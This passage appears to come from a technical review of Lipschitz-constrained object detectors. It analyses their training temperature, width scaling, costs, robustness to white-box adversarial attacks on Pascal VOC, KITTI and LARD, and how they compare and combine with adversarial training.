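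Accuracy suffers at low temperatures because larger leads on some examples can cause others to be misclassified. Suppose there are three background examples at x = 0 and one car at x = 1, and f(x) is the lead of "car" over "background", with a slope of at most 1. The best function climbs by exactly 1 between the two points, so training only sets its height. At τ = 1, the loss is lowest with f(0) = −1.39 and f(1) = −0.39, which labels the car as background. At τ = 10, the best values are −0.56 and 0.44, and all four examples are correct. However, a change of 0.56 in x can now flip the background examples, which withstood any change below 1.39 at τ = 1. The example's three-to-one ratio is also the highest ratio of background boxes to object boxes that Liu and colleagues allow when they train the original SSD.

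At very low temperatures, the gradient is almost the same for every example, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Training then maximises the average lead, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be little better than guessing even when the classes don't overlap. At very high temperatures, the network resembles an unconstrained one and can overfit in the same way. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, higher temperatures required more training images before accuracy on new images caught up with training accuracy.

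Apart from a factor of 1/τ in the loss, training f at temperature τ is the same as training τf with ordinary cross-entropy. A 1-Lipschitz network at τ = 10 therefore learns like a 10-Lipschitz network at τ = 1, although the temperature doesn't change the limits on the layers.

Papers define the temperature differently. Brau and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature t, so t corresponds to 1/τ and a larger t favours robustness. During training, they also subtract an offset from the correct score, typically √2 · L · ε, which is about 4.2 when L = 1 and ε = 3. Other classifier losses focus on the closest rival class, or reduce the gradient for examples whose lead is already large. Béthune and colleagues favour hinge losses, which stop increasing a lead once it reaches a chosen value. Lébé and colleagues report results only for the temperature.

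### Temperature in LipSSD

SSD's loss combines cross-entropy for the classes with a smooth ℓ1 loss for the boxes, which grows with the error in the predicted coordinates. Lébé and colleagues apply the temperature τ only to the cross-entropy. They trained several copies of SLipSSD on Pascal VOC at different temperatures and measured mAP@50 on clean images and under *TOG*'s vanishing attack with ε = 3. Lowering τ reduced clean mAP@50 and raised mAP@50 under attack.

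The vanishing attack works on the whole loss and may act mainly through the class scores, so they repeated the test with an attack aimed only at the box positions and still found the trade-off. They hypothesize that the temperature changes the features the backbone learns, which the box head also uses. They connect this with earlier research that links a network's robustness to the kind of features it relies on, and a detector's robustness to its backbone.

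This is plausible, but their experiment can't rule out two other explanations. First, an attack on the box positions also disturbs the class scores, and mAP@50 depends on both, so larger leads could improve mAP@50 even if the boxes move just as far. Second, at a high τ the classification gradient vanishes for boxes with a large lead, so the box loss has more influence on the shared backbone. Measuring how far the boxes move under attack would test the first explanation, and reweighting the box loss would test the second.

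Lébé and colleagues don't list the temperature τ among their training settings, so anyone rebuilding LipSSD has to search for a value. Massena and colleagues used 20 for street scenes and 5 for photographs of pets and for medical images, which gives a rough starting range. They also found that their most accurate network, trained at a high temperature, was not robust enough to give useful certificates. Each value tried requires a separate training run, and both clean and attacked mAP should guide the choice, measured on images kept separate from the test set.

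The temperature also matters after training, when SSD turns scores into confidences. With 21 classes, if the other 20 scores are equal, the background score must exceed them by about 4.4 before their confidences drop below SSD's cut-off of 0.01. If the softmax multiplies the scores by τ = 10, a gap of 0.44 is enough. A detector trained at τ = 10 but run at τ = 1 could therefore pass thousands of background boxes to non-maximum suppression and rank the real detections differently. Lébé and colleagues don't say which temperature they use after training. Keeping the training temperature in the softmax is safer, and it doesn't change the scores or their Lipschitz bound.

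### The scaling in SLipSSD

SLipSSD adds a second control. It multiplies the output of each convolution by

√(fan-out / fan-in),

where fan-in and fan-out count the connections into and out of a layer's units. Under the usual definition for convolutions, both include the kernel area, which cancels, so the ratio is simply output channels over input channels. The factor is 4.6 for the first layer of VGG16, which turns 3 channels into 64, and √2 for each layer that doubles the number of channels.

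The factor comes from *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023), which is about training very wide networks, not robustness. Yang and colleagues want to keep the typical feature value near 1 however many features a layer has. For example, a vector of 64 ones has a Euclidean length of 8. If an orthogonal layer maps it to 128 values, the length is still 8, so the typical value drops to 8/√128, or about 0.71. Multiplying by √2 brings it back to 1. They apply the same rule to each training update so that the features also change noticeably as the network learns.

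Massena and colleagues introduced the factor to constrained convolutions because small activations made training unstable. The factor let them replace batch normalisation with a step that only subtracts the mean. Lébé and colleagues adopted the factor because they found Pascal VOC especially difficult.

The factor only compensates for changes in width. Nine of VGG16's 13 convolutions have as many output channels as input channels, so their factor is exactly 1 and doesn't restore the signal that RKO's correction of 1/3 removes. The factor may even be too small where SSD's extra layers narrow, such as the first, which reduces 1,024 channels to 256 and so has a factor of 1/2. If the incoming features have no particular alignment with the weights, an orthogonal layer of this shape already keeps the typical value unchanged, and the factor then halves it. Yang and colleagues assume in their calculation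 for untrained weights that layers don't narrow in this way, although they argue that training aligns features with weights.

Scaling the features and raising the temperature τ have similar effects on the class scores. Multiplying the input to a convolution, GroupSort or pooling layer by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, apart from the biases, so enlarging the features inside the network mostly enlarges the final scores. A higher τ also enlarges the scores in the loss. LipSSD might therefore match SLipSSD's clean accuracy without the scaling if it used a higher temperature, but the temperature study covers only SLipSSD.

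### Recipe and cost

The settings come from Lébé and colleagues, who tested their detectors on Pascal VOC, on KITTI (road scenes) and on LARD (airport runways).

| Setting | Standard SSD | LipSSD and SLipSSD |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate, Pascal VOC | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Learning rate, KITTI and LARD | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | None |
| Image size, Pascal VOC | 300 × 300 | 300 × 300 |
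| Image size, KITTI and LARD | 1024 × 1024 | 1024 × 1024 |
| Image augmentation | Standard for SSD300 | Standard for SSD300 |
| Training time | 1× | About 2× |
| Extra cost at inference | – | None |

Leaving out weight decay makes little difference to the RKO layers. They divide their free parameters by the spectral norm, so halving all the parameters yields exactly the same convolution. The box head is unconstrained, however, and applying weight decay to it alone would be an easy way to discourage large weights there. Massena and colleagues trained their constrained networks with a weight decay of 0.0001, so weight decay is compatible with constrained training.

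Lébé and colleagues do not give a batch size or a number of training epochs. For 1024 × 1024 street scenes, Massena and colleagues used batches of 8 and 200 epochs, with a learning rate that fell gradually from 0.001 to 0.000001. These settings were for a different architecture and optimiser, so they are only a starting point.

As with AOC, the relative slowdown depends on the batch size. With small images, Massena and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.36 times for batches of 30 and 1.09 times for batches of 100. If the method added a fixed amount of time to each update, the slowdown would fall only to about 1.4, so something else in their set-up must also have reduced it.

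Exporting the trained detector to ordinary convolutions removes the extra computation at inference. The export must run enough Björck iterations for the weights to converge, and the stored kernels must include RKO's correction and, for SLipSSD, the width factor. If the network applies a factor after adding the bias, the exported bias must also be multiplied by that factor. Running the original and exported detectors on the same images shows whether their scores agree.

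GroupSort and ℓ2-norm pooling stay in the exported network, so "no extra cost" refers to the convolutions.

### When training fails

A loss that levels off well above 0 is normal for a constrained detector and is little indication of whether it has learned. Comparing mAP on training and validation images is more informative. If both are low and close together, the network is probably underfitting and τ may be too small. A high training mAP with a much lower validation mAP suggests that τ is too large or that there are too few images. If clean mAP is good but the detector withstands attacks no better than an ordinary one, lowering τ is again the first thing to try.

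A complete failure is harder to diagnose. In his 2024 student project, Tran trained a small SSD on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. He built the core of the network from SLL layers. These need equal numbers of input and output channels, so he used other convolutions at the entry and exit and tried three versions of them. He attacked each resulting detector with his own ℓ2 attack at ε = 0.5.

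| Detector | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small SSD | 78.79 | 42.07 |
| SLL core, spectral normalisation at entry and exit | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SLL core, ordinary convolutions at entry and exit | 78.67 | 58.60 |
| SLL core, ℓ2-normalised weights at entry and exit | 61.75 | 52.63 |

Tran concludes that a fully 1-Lipschitz detector is currently impractical. He prefers the version with ℓ2-normalised weights because its performance fell least under attack and it produced few false detections. The version with ordinary convolutions at the entry and exit, however, had a higher mAP on both clean and attacked images. That version had a global Lipschitz constant of about 95, mostly because of its unconstrained first and last layers. It had 7 million parameters, about 20 times as many as the ordinary SSD, but practically the same clean mAP.

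The 0.00 is weak evidence against constrained detectors, because it comes from one informal experiment that differs from LipSSD in many ways:

| | Tran's 0.00 version | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|
| Images | House numbers | Everyday objects, roads, runways |
| Constrained layers | SLL with spectral normalisation | RKO, with AOC for fc6 |
| Class outputs | Constrained | Constrained |
| Box outputs | Constrained | Free |
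| Temperature in the loss | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Attacks | One, ε = 0.5 | Six, ε = 1 or more |

LipSSD learned with a constrained backbone and constrained class outputs, so those two constraints alone can't cause a total failure. The constrained box outputs may have kept Tran's detector from placing boxes accurately. An untuned loss may also have left every box labelled as background, as in the example with one car and three background points.

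A third possibility is that the detector learned something but the post-processing discarded it. SVHN has ten digit classes, so each box has 11 scores, including one for "background". If the correct digit's score is 1 higher than the other ten, and those are all equal, its confidence is only 0.21, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the box. An mAP of 0 is therefore a reason to check the raw scores before changing the architecture. If boxes on objects score higher for the right class than boxes on background do, the problem is the softmax temperature or the cut-off. If they don't, the next steps are to raise τ and retrain, and then to remove the constraint on the box outputs.

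## Measuring what is lost in accuracy and gained in robustness

Whether a constraint is worth having depends on two measurements, the detector's mAP@50 on ordinary test images (its *clean* mAP) and its mAP@50 on the same images after an attack. Lébé and colleagues used both to compare SSD with two constrained detectors, SLipSSD and LipSSD, on Pascal VOC, KITTI and LARD. Both constrained detectors withstood every attack better than SSD on all three datasets. Their clean mAP was 14 to 22 points lower than SSD's on Pascal VOC and at most 3 points lower on KITTI and LARD, but the perturbations on those two datasets were also much fainter.

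### The six attacks

All six attacks are *white-box*, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate its gradients. This is the right setting for a worst-case test because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone copies the network.

Two of the attacks use *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps that each increase a chosen loss, while keeping the total change within the budget. One uses the classification loss to disrupt labels and confidences, and the other uses the localisation loss to disrupt box positions, with 40 steps each. *Dense adversary generation* (DAG) takes 100 steps and is meant to give many candidate boxes the wrong class at once. The remaining three are *TOG*'s fabrication, vanishing and mislabelling attacks, with 50 steps each.

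Lébé and colleagues score all of them by mAP@50, which is a poor measure of fabrication. In the earlier example with four buses, the detector's average precision was 0.68. If an attacker adds a hundred imaginary buses, all with lower confidence than the four original reports, the average precision is still 0.68, because the false reports rank below every correct one. But a car that brakes for imaginary buses would be useless. Among Tran's detectors, for example, the one with the highest mAP under attack produced many false positives. A better measure of fabrication would be the number of false detections above the confidence cut-off that the system will use.

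### Putting the budgets on a common scale

Lébé and colleagues use ε = 3 for their main test on Pascal VOC and ε = 1 for KITTI and LARD. The KITTI and LARD images are also larger, so the perturbation is even fainter than the smaller ε suggests. The table converts each ε to grey levels, the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file, by dividing it by the square root of the number of values in the image and multiplying by 255.

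| Test | Image size | ε | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | ε with the same change at 300 × 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, main test | 300 × 300 | 3 | 1.47 | 3 |
| Pascal VOC, larger budget | 300 × 300 | 5 | 2.45 | 5 |
| KITTI and LARD, main test | 1024 × 1024 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| KITTI, larger budget | 1024 × 1024 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

By this measure, the main attack on Pascal VOC is ten times as strong as the main attack on KITTI and LARD. Matching it at 1024 × 1024 would take a budget of about 10.2, more than three times the larger KITTI budget.

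An attacker can concentrate the perturbation on one object instead of spreading it evenly over the image. On an object of 50 × 50 pixels, a budget of ε = 1 then changes each value by about 3 grey levels, whatever the size of the image. If there are nine such objects and the attacker divides the budget equally, each gets a perturbation of length 1/3, because the squared lengths have to add up to 1. The same ε is therefore more dangerous for an image with one small object than for an image of a busy street. LARD images usually contain one or a few very small runways, while KITTI images contain several objects of different sizes.

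Rounding also matters at these budgets. With ε = 1, an attacker can change about 65,000 values by one grey level, which is 2% of the values in a 1024 × 1024 colour image. Spreading the same budget evenly would change every value by only 0.14 levels, and rounding would erase that change when the image was saved in an ordinary 8-bit file. An attack that works on decimal pixel values may therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a stored image. Repeating the measurement after rounding would show by how much.

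### Pascal VOC

The Pascal VOC test uses about 16,000 training images and 4,952 test images. At ε = 3, the mAP@50 scores are:

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD, classification | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| PGD, localisation | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
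| TOG mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

SSD is practically useless under every attack. LipSSD keeps 59% of its clean score under the localisation attack and 92% under mislabelling, but only 29% under the classification attack. SLipSSD falls between SSD and LipSSD on both measures, with higher clean accuracy than LipSSD but less resistance to attack.

For a worst-case claim, the lowest number in each column matters most, because an attacker can choose the method. The lowest values are 0.0 for SSD, 7.0 for SLipSSD and 16.6 for LipSSD. LipSSD is clearly the best of the three, but a detector with an mAP of 16.6 misses or misplaces most objects. An attacker who picked the most damaging method separately for each image could probably lower the score further.

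The scores in the last column also vary widely by attack. Any attack that disrupts the class scores lowers mAP, whatever its stated aim, so an attacker who reduced LipSSD's mAP to 37.4 with the vanishing attack could have reduced it much further with the classification attack. *TOG*'s attacks are evidently some way from the worst case against a constrained detector. This shortfall isn't noticeable against SSD, because all the attacks work on it.

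Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share p of the images carry the localisation attack, and that mAP averages over images, which is only roughly true. LipSSD loses 22.1 points to SSD on clean images and gains 30.6 on attacked ones, so the two are equal when

22.1(1 − p) = 30.6p,

or p ≈ 0.42. Below that share SSD has the highest average of the three detectors, and above it LipSSD does. SLipSSD is never the best choice in this calculation, although under mislabelling it comes first when between 26% and 41% of the images are attacked ones. Few systems will face attacks this often. The argument for LipSSD on data like Pascal VOC therefore has to rest on the harm a successful attack would cause, and not on average accuracy.

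At the higher budget of ε = 5, SLipSSD scores only 7.2 under the localisation attack, 13.6 under mislabelling and 0.7 under DAG. Lébé and colleagues also varied the budget of the localisation attack and found that both constrained detectors outperform SSD even at small budgets, although they score lower without an attack.

### KITTI and LARD

KITTI has three classes (cars, cyclists and pedestrians), and LARD has only runways, in images from flight simulators. Lébé and colleagues trained on about 5,000 KITTI images and 57,000 LARD images. At ε = 1, they report:

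| Attack | KITTI: SSD | KITTI: SLipSSD | KITTI: LipSSD | LARD: SSD | LARD: SLipSSD | LARD: LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| PGD, classification | 22.9 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| PGD, localisation | 27.5 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 1.6 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| DAG | 20.9 | 67.2 | 73.6 | – | – | – |
| TOG fabrication | 21.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 45.8 |
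| TOG vanishing | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 |
| TOG mislabelling | 34.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 | – | – | – |

DAG and mislabelling have no LARD scores, presumably because a detector with one object class has no wrong object class to report.

The KITTI results favour constrained detectors most. SLipSSD matches SSD on clean images and scores at least 30 points higher under every attack. LipSSD scores 3 mAP points lower than SSD on clean images, but its mAP never falls below 65.3 under attack. By the same rough calculation as before, LipSSD overtakes SSD once about 7% of the images carry the localisation attack, while SLipSSD is ahead however few images carry it.

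Lébé and colleagues write that SLipSSD beats LipSSD on KITTI under both vanishing and mislabelling. Their own figures for mislabelling are 76.3 and 76.4, so the two are level there. Where SLipSSD does lead, it is because it starts from a higher clean score, and the advantage disappears at ε = 3:

| Attack on KITTI, ε = 3 | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, localisation | 7.0 | 34.4 | 48.9 |
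| TOG fabrication | 5.7 | 25.0 | 46.3 |
| TOG vanishing | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |
| TOG mislabelling | 13.4 | 47.8 | 72.8 |

Between ε = 1 and ε = 3, SLipSSD loses 33 points under the vanishing attack and LipSSD loses 11, as expected from their different Lipschitz constants. Comparing them at a single small ε can therefore favour the wrong detector. Anyone choosing between the two for a road system first has to decide how large a perturbation it should withstand.

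On LARD, the clean scores are even closer together, but the attacks do far more damage. The localisation attack lowers LipSSD's score from 94.8 to 20.3, whereas with the same ε it lowers the score by only 6 points on KITTI. This is probably partly because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation budget on a single small runway.

Some objects are too small and faint for any detector to be both accurate and robust on them. Suppose a runway is as small and faint as the car in the training example, so that a perturbation of length 1.73 erases it. A detector that is right about the image both with and without the runway must change its answer somewhere between the two, so at least one of them is within 0.87 of the change. With ε = 1, an attacker can then either hide the runway or make the detector report one that isn't there. If many of LARD's runways are this small and faint, some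 of the lost mAP is unavoidable.

### LipFCOS

Lébé and colleagues repeated the ε = 1 tests with FCOS and LipFCOS:

| Attack | KITTI: FCOS | KITTI: LipFCOS | LARD: FCOS | LARD: LipFCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.7 | 74.7 | 96.5 | 88.8 |
| PGD, classification | 35.1 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 67.1 |
| PGD, localisation | 36.9 | 70.7 | 2.2 | 37.4 |
| DAG | 37.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| TOG fabrication | 44.1 | 73.5 | 7.5 | 87.7 |
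| TOG vanishing | 57.5 | 74.0 | 5.2 | 82.4 |
| TOG mislabelling | 66.7 | 74.7 | – | – |

On KITTI, constrained FCOS behaves similarly to LipSSD. The constraint lowers clean mAP by 4 points, and the mislabelling attack then has no measurable effect. Part of this resistance comes from FCOS itself, since unconstrained FCOS scores 66.7 under mislabelling, compared with 34.8 for SSD.

The runway results are more surprising. LipFCOS scores 82.4 under the vanishing attack, while LipSSD scores 47.7. Unless the attack is poorly suited to FCOS, most LARD runways must be distinct enough for a detector to keep finding them at ε = 1, so their small size can't explain all of LipSSD's losses. LipFCOS loses 7.7 points of clean mAP here, the largest clean loss outside Pascal VOC.

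On LARD, LipFCOS is weakest under the localisation attack, at 37.4, possibly because its box and centerness layers are unconstrained. LipSSD's box head is also unconstrained, but on Pascal VOC and KITTI the classification attack hurts LipSSD more than the localisation attack does. Nobody has tried constraining the box outputs of either detector. Doing so might help a runway detector based on FCOS but do little for LipSSD on roads.

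### Why the cost is so much higher on Pascal VOC

The datasets differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Pascal VOC | KITTI | LARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Training images | About 16,000 | About 5,000 | About 57,000 |
| Input size | 300 × 300 | 1024 × 1024 | 1024 × 1024 |
| Clean change, SLipSSD | −13.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Clean change, LipSSD | −22.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
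| Clean change, LipFCOS | Not tested | −4.0 | −7.7 |

Lébé and colleagues hypothesise that the task is harder on datasets like Pascal VOC, and that a constrained detector may need a more complex network to handle it. The obvious possible reason is the number of classes. A runway detector only has to tell runways from everything else, while a Pascal VOC detector also has to tell cats from dogs and sofas from chairs, in photographs taken anywhere. But the number of classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since LipFCOS loses more accuracy on LARD's single class than on KITTI's three.

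The amount of training data alone doesn't explain the difference, because KITTI has the fewest images and still shows little loss. A constraint may even help when images are scarce. In classification experiments with little data, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* reports that a strict constraint could lower accuracy but substantially narrowed the gap between performance on training and new data. Dropout worked better for this purpose. A similar effect may have helped SLipSSD on KITTI, but its lead of 0.2 points is too small to be evidence of this.

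A Lipschitz constraint limits a detector's confidence much less on larger images. Going from 300 to 1024 pixels makes everything in the picture 3.4 times as wide and high. The car in the training example then changes the image by 5.9 instead of 1.73, so a 1-Lipschitz detector's confidence in it can reach 0.985 instead of 0.77, even though the detector's layers are just as constrained.

The enlargement can also be counted as a layer, as in a feature pyramid. A 1-Lipschitz detector that runs on an image enlarged s times then has a constant of up to s relative to the original image. Some of the robustness that detectors seem to gain on KITTI and LARD without losing accuracy may therefore come from a looser constraint combined with a fainter attack. The setup is still realistic, because real systems run at high resolution and attackers face a more visible object. But 300 × 300 and 1024 × 1024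 results are a poor basis for saying that one dataset is harder than another.

Pretraining is the remaining possible explanation. If the standard SSD started from ImageNet weights, this probably helped it most on Pascal VOC, whose everyday objects resemble ImageNet's.

Besides training SSD from random weights, three experiments would help to separate these causes: training both SSD and LipSSD on Pascal VOC at a higher resolution, on KITTI at 300 × 300, and on a three-class subset of Pascal VOC. Each comparison needs the two detectors to be trained under the same conditions. Until someone runs these experiments, resolution and pretraining look at least as likely as the number of classes to explain much of the 22 points.

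### Noise and blur at sea

*Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea*, an older study by Becktor and colleagues, reports that a constrained RetinaNet outperformed the standard version under moderate noise on the group's own maritime images.

This result supports using constraints to protect against bad cameras and bad weather. It is much weaker evidence of protection against attacks, as the experiment with handwritten digits showed, because an attack can change a class score far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five grey levels, covers a 300 × 300 colour image. Its ℓ2 length is about 0.02 × 520, or 10.4, more than three times the budget of the Pascal VOC attacks. But the noise points in a random direction, so if a class score is a linear function of the image with a Lipschitz constant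 of 1, the noise typically moves it by only 0.02, while an attack of the same length can move it by 10.4.

The worst case is 520 times as bad as the typical one, and the ratio grows with the number of pixels. A detector with a Lipschitz constant of 10 could pass a demanding noise test, since its linear score would typically move by 0.2, and still have no useful resistance to an attacker. Constraining a detector reduces its sensitivity in every direction, including random ones, so it should also cope better with noise, provided that its leads don't shrink along with its sensitivity.

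Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, list blur, adverse weather and occlusion alongside noise as common causes of failure in existing detectors. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees little against occlusion, because occlusion is a very large perturbation in the ℓ2 norm. Changing every colour value in a patch of 50 × 50 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 26. A ship detector needs separate tests for each condition, because neither the noise results nor the white-box results can replace them.

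### Checking a robustness result

A high mAP under attack may only mean that the attack was weak. The difficult case is *gradient masking*, in which a network's gradients vanish or point in directions that don't help the attacker, so gradient-based attacks fail even though damaging perturbations exist. One sign of masking is a score that stays high however large the perturbation budget, because a large enough perturbation can replace the image with another one.

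LipSSD and SLipSSD don't show this sign. Their scores fall steadily as the budget grows, and SLipSSD is close to 0 under DAG at ε = 5. In the successful fabrication attacks that Lébé and colleagues examined, the perturbations against SSD were mostly shapeless noise, while those against LipSSD gathered around car-like structures on KITTI and often followed runway-like structures on LARD. Gradients that lead to recognisable structures are probably not misleading, although Lébé and colleagues caution that the pictures are not proof of anything about all possible perturbations.

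More direct checks take little compute compared with training. The evaluator can run the same attacks with several times as many steps and from several random starting points, and report the lowest score. If LipSSD's 16.6 on Pascal VOC dropped to 10 after 400 steps, the 40-step score would have overstated its robustness. The evaluator can also add *black-box* attacks, which don't use the detector's gradients, such as perturbations made against an ordinary SSD and then applied to LipSSD. These should do less damage than white-box attacks. If they do more, the gradients are misleading. All six of Lébé and colleagues' attacks are white-box, so they don't provide this comparison.

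An *adaptive* attack is designed against a specific defence. Lébé and colleagues took their attacks from work on ordinary detectors. One difference in a constrained detector is that its class scores are close together, so the softmax spreads the loss over many boxes, including background boxes that will never appear in the output. An attack on the total loss may then waste much of its budget, and an attack aimed only at the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression could be considerably stronger. For LipFCOS, the unconstrained centerness output is another natural target, but none of the six attacks explicitly targets it.

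The choice of norm limits what the scores can tell a buyer or a regulator. Many robustness tests use ℓ∞ budgets, and these translate into long ℓ2 perturbations:

| Largest change to any value | Possible ℓ2 length at 300 × 300 | Possible ℓ2 length at 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 grey levels | 8.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 grey levels | 16.3 | 55.6 |

An attacker who may change every value by a single grey level has more than twice the largest budget in the KITTI tests, so LipSSD's resistance at ε = 1 or 3 is not reliable evidence of how it would perform in a test at 8 grey levels. *Patch* attacks, in which someone puts a printed pattern on a sign or a vehicle, differ even more from the KITTI tests because they change a small area by as much as the attacker likes. They may be the more realistic threat to a road system, since the attacker doesn't need access to the camera's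 data.

The tables give one score for each detector and attack, with no spread over repeated training runs. Two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by a few tenths of a point, so SLipSSD's slightly higher clean scores on KITTI and LARD are best read as ties. Another random seed would be very unlikely to close the gaps of 30 points or more under attack on KITTI.

On LARD, the attacked scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen images, because attacking all 52,000 test images at that resolution would take too long. If LipSSD's score of 45.8 under fabrication is treated as the percentage of images it gets right, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the 95% range is roughly ±3 points. That is small compared with the 41.5-point gap between LipSSD and SSD, which scores 4.3. It matters more for the 5-point differences between LipSSD and SLipSSD under the two PGD attacks, especially as retraining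 would add its own variation. The clean scores in the table use the full test set, whose mAP differs from the subset's, so subtracting an attacked score from a clean one gives only an approximate loss.

Better measures of location would also help, because mAP@50 tolerates shifts that are large errors for an aircraft lining up with a runway. Scores at a stricter overlap threshold, such as 75%, or the average distance that boxes move under attack, would show whether LipSSD's unconstrained box head matters.

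Above all, the results need independent replication. Tran's project is the closest to an independent test, but its set-up differs too much from LipSSD's to count as a replication. Tran also prefers the detector with the smallest drop, which is a misleading measure on its own because his version that detected nothing had no drop at all. KITTI would require the least training for a replication, with only 5,000 training images. Training SSD, SLipSSD and LipSSD at least three times each and attacking them at ε = 1, 3 and 10 would show whether the small loss of accuracy on clean images is real and whether any robustness remains at the per-pixel strength used in the Pascal VOC tests.

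## Adversarial training and other defences compared and combined

Adversarial training, in which a detector is trained on attacked images, is the most common defence for object detectors. On Pascal VOC, it protected a standard SSD much better than the Lipschitz constraint alone protected SLipSSD, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. Combining the two improved robustness to some attacks and slightly reduced it for others.

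### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

L is the detection loss, x is a training image and y is its list of true boxes and labels. The inner maximisation attacks the image, and the outer minimisation updates the weights as usual on the attacked image. The inner problem is intractable to solve exactly, so training approximates the solution with one or more gradient steps. The detector learns to withstand the perturbations that those steps find, with no guarantee about any others.

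The attack also accounts for most of the computation in training. With ten steps, each weight update needs ten extra forward and backward passes, so training takes about eleven times as long.

A detector's loss has a classification part and a localisation part, and an attack can increase either one or their sum. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the pixel gradients of the two parts and found that they differ in size and partly in direction. If brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the localisation loss by 2, an attack on the sum brightens the pixel, which makes the object harder to label but easier to locate.

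Their method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), keeps the two parts separate. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the image.
2. Take one step that increases the classification loss.
3. From the same starting point, take one step that increases the localisation loss.
4. Keep whichever attacked image has the larger total loss, and update the weights on it.

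Zhang and Wang trained versions of SSD on Pascal VOC and let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels (an ℓ∞ bound). The table gives mAP@50.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
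| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training against classification attacks protected the detector from localisation attacks better than training against localisation attacks did, which is possible because the two tasks share a backbone. However, adversarial training made the detector much less accurate on clean images, with MTD lowering mAP by 24 points.

Avoiding conflicting gradients is unlikely to be why MTD works better. For a small step, following the gradient of the summed loss raises the total loss at least as much as following the gradient of either part alone, so MTD tends to train on slightly easier examples than the simple method, which uses the sum. MTD's advantage also disappeared later, when Li, Chen and Hu (2023) trained SSD both ways in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. The version trained on the sum scored 20.7 under the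 classification attack and 37.7 under the localisation attack, while the MTD version scored 19.6 and 38.1. MTD is therefore best seen as a typical form of adversarial training, not an especially strong one.

### MTD with a Lipschitz constraint

Lébé and colleagues applied MTD to SSD and SLipSSD on Pascal VOC. They used ℓ2 perturbations with ε = 1 for training and ε = 5 for testing. Training included the classification and localisation attacks but not the other four.

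| Attack | SLipSSD | MTD-SSD with batch normalisation | MTD-SSD | SLipSSD-MTD | Last column minus MTD-SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 65.1 | 46.6 | 64.1 | 61.2 | −2.9 |
| PGD, classification (seen) | 2.7 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 13.2 | −3.6 |
| PGD, localisation (seen) | 7.2 | 24.9 | 33.3 | 31.9 | −1.4 |
| DAG | 0.7 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 20.3 | +5.2 |
| TOG fabrication | 8.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 36.2 | +3.6 |
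| TOG vanishing | 7.3 | 21.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 | +1.6 |
| TOG mislabelling | 13.6 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 53.7 | +15.3 |

MTD-SSD and SLipSSD are about equally accurate on clean images, but MTD-SSD scores 14 to 26 points higher under every attack. Under the classification and localisation attacks, MTD-SSD scores as much at ε = 5 as LipSSD does at ε = 3, and its clean mAP is 7.5 points higher than LipSSD's. On this dataset, adversarial training is probably a better choice than Lipschitz constraints for anyone who can use only one of them, unless they need a bound.

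Lébé and colleagues describe the methods as complementary and report a gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks. The 15-point gain is on the mislabelling attack, and the constraint adds an average of 3.5 points on the other three unseen attacks. Mislabelling is also the least damaging attack on both detectors, so an attacker who only wants to lower mAP would choose another one. MTD-SSD's lowest score is 15.1, under DAG, and SLipSSD-MTD's is 13.2, under the classification attack, so MTD-SSD, which lacks the constraint, does slightly better in the worst case.

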